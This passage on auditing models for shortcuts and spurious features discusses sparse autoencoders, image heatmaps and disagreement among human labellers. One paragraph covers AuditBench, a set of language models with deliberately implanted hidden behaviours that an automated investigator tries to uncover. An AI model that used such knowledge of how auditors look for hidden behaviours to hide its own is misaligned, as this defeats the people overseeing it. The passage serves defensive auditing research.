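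An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut is in the second situation. The phrase "I hope it is correct" in Tulu-3's answers is the kind of discovery Peng and colleagues have in mind, since nobody would have thought to train a classifier for it. But a success like this shows only that autoencoders can find something, not how much they miss. If a dictionary lacks rare features, failing to find a shortcut with it is weak evidence that none exists.

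After finding a suspicious latent, the auditor still needs to know which inputs contain the cue. Given the poor results on known concepts, the latent may be an unreliable detector, so it would be safer to label some examples and train an ordinary classifier on the activations.

*AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 language models with 14 kinds of implanted behaviour, and an automated investigator has to discover what is wrong with each model. The investigator did best with tools that don't look inside the model, which raises the question of whether looking inside helps an auditor find hidden faults. This result is a strong reason to begin by testing a language model's outputs, which also usually takes fewer resources.

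The result may not apply to shortcuts. Researchers implanted these behaviours on purpose, whereas a natural shortcut is a by-product of the data and may have a weaker effect or appear only with an unusual cue. An investigator can also ask a language model many different questions and notice strange replies. It can't do that with a classifier that returns only a label for an X-ray, and trying many inputs won't help much if none contains the cue.

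### Deciding which features are spurious

A person or program still has to sort the features that all of these searches produce into core and spurious. Wang and colleagues suggest automating this for images with a program that outlines the class object and flags any feature whose heatmap lies mostly outside it. This rule would correctly flag the water around an otter. However, it would accept graffiti on a freight car, one of the clearest shortcuts in ImageNet, as a core feature because the graffiti lies inside the outline. A class such as "lakeshore" has no separate object to outline, and the water is part of what defines the class.

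Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the class. One feature in Wang and colleagues' network responds to flowers, which makes it core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies, so people can't label a feature once and reuse that label for every class.

People don't always agree either. For the Alpine ibex, a wild goat, three of the five workers judged one feature to be spurious and two judged it to be core, so it went on the list of spurious features. Their written reasons show that they also disagreed about what the feature was. One thought the heatmap marked the animal's head and leg, while two others thought it marked the mountain behind.
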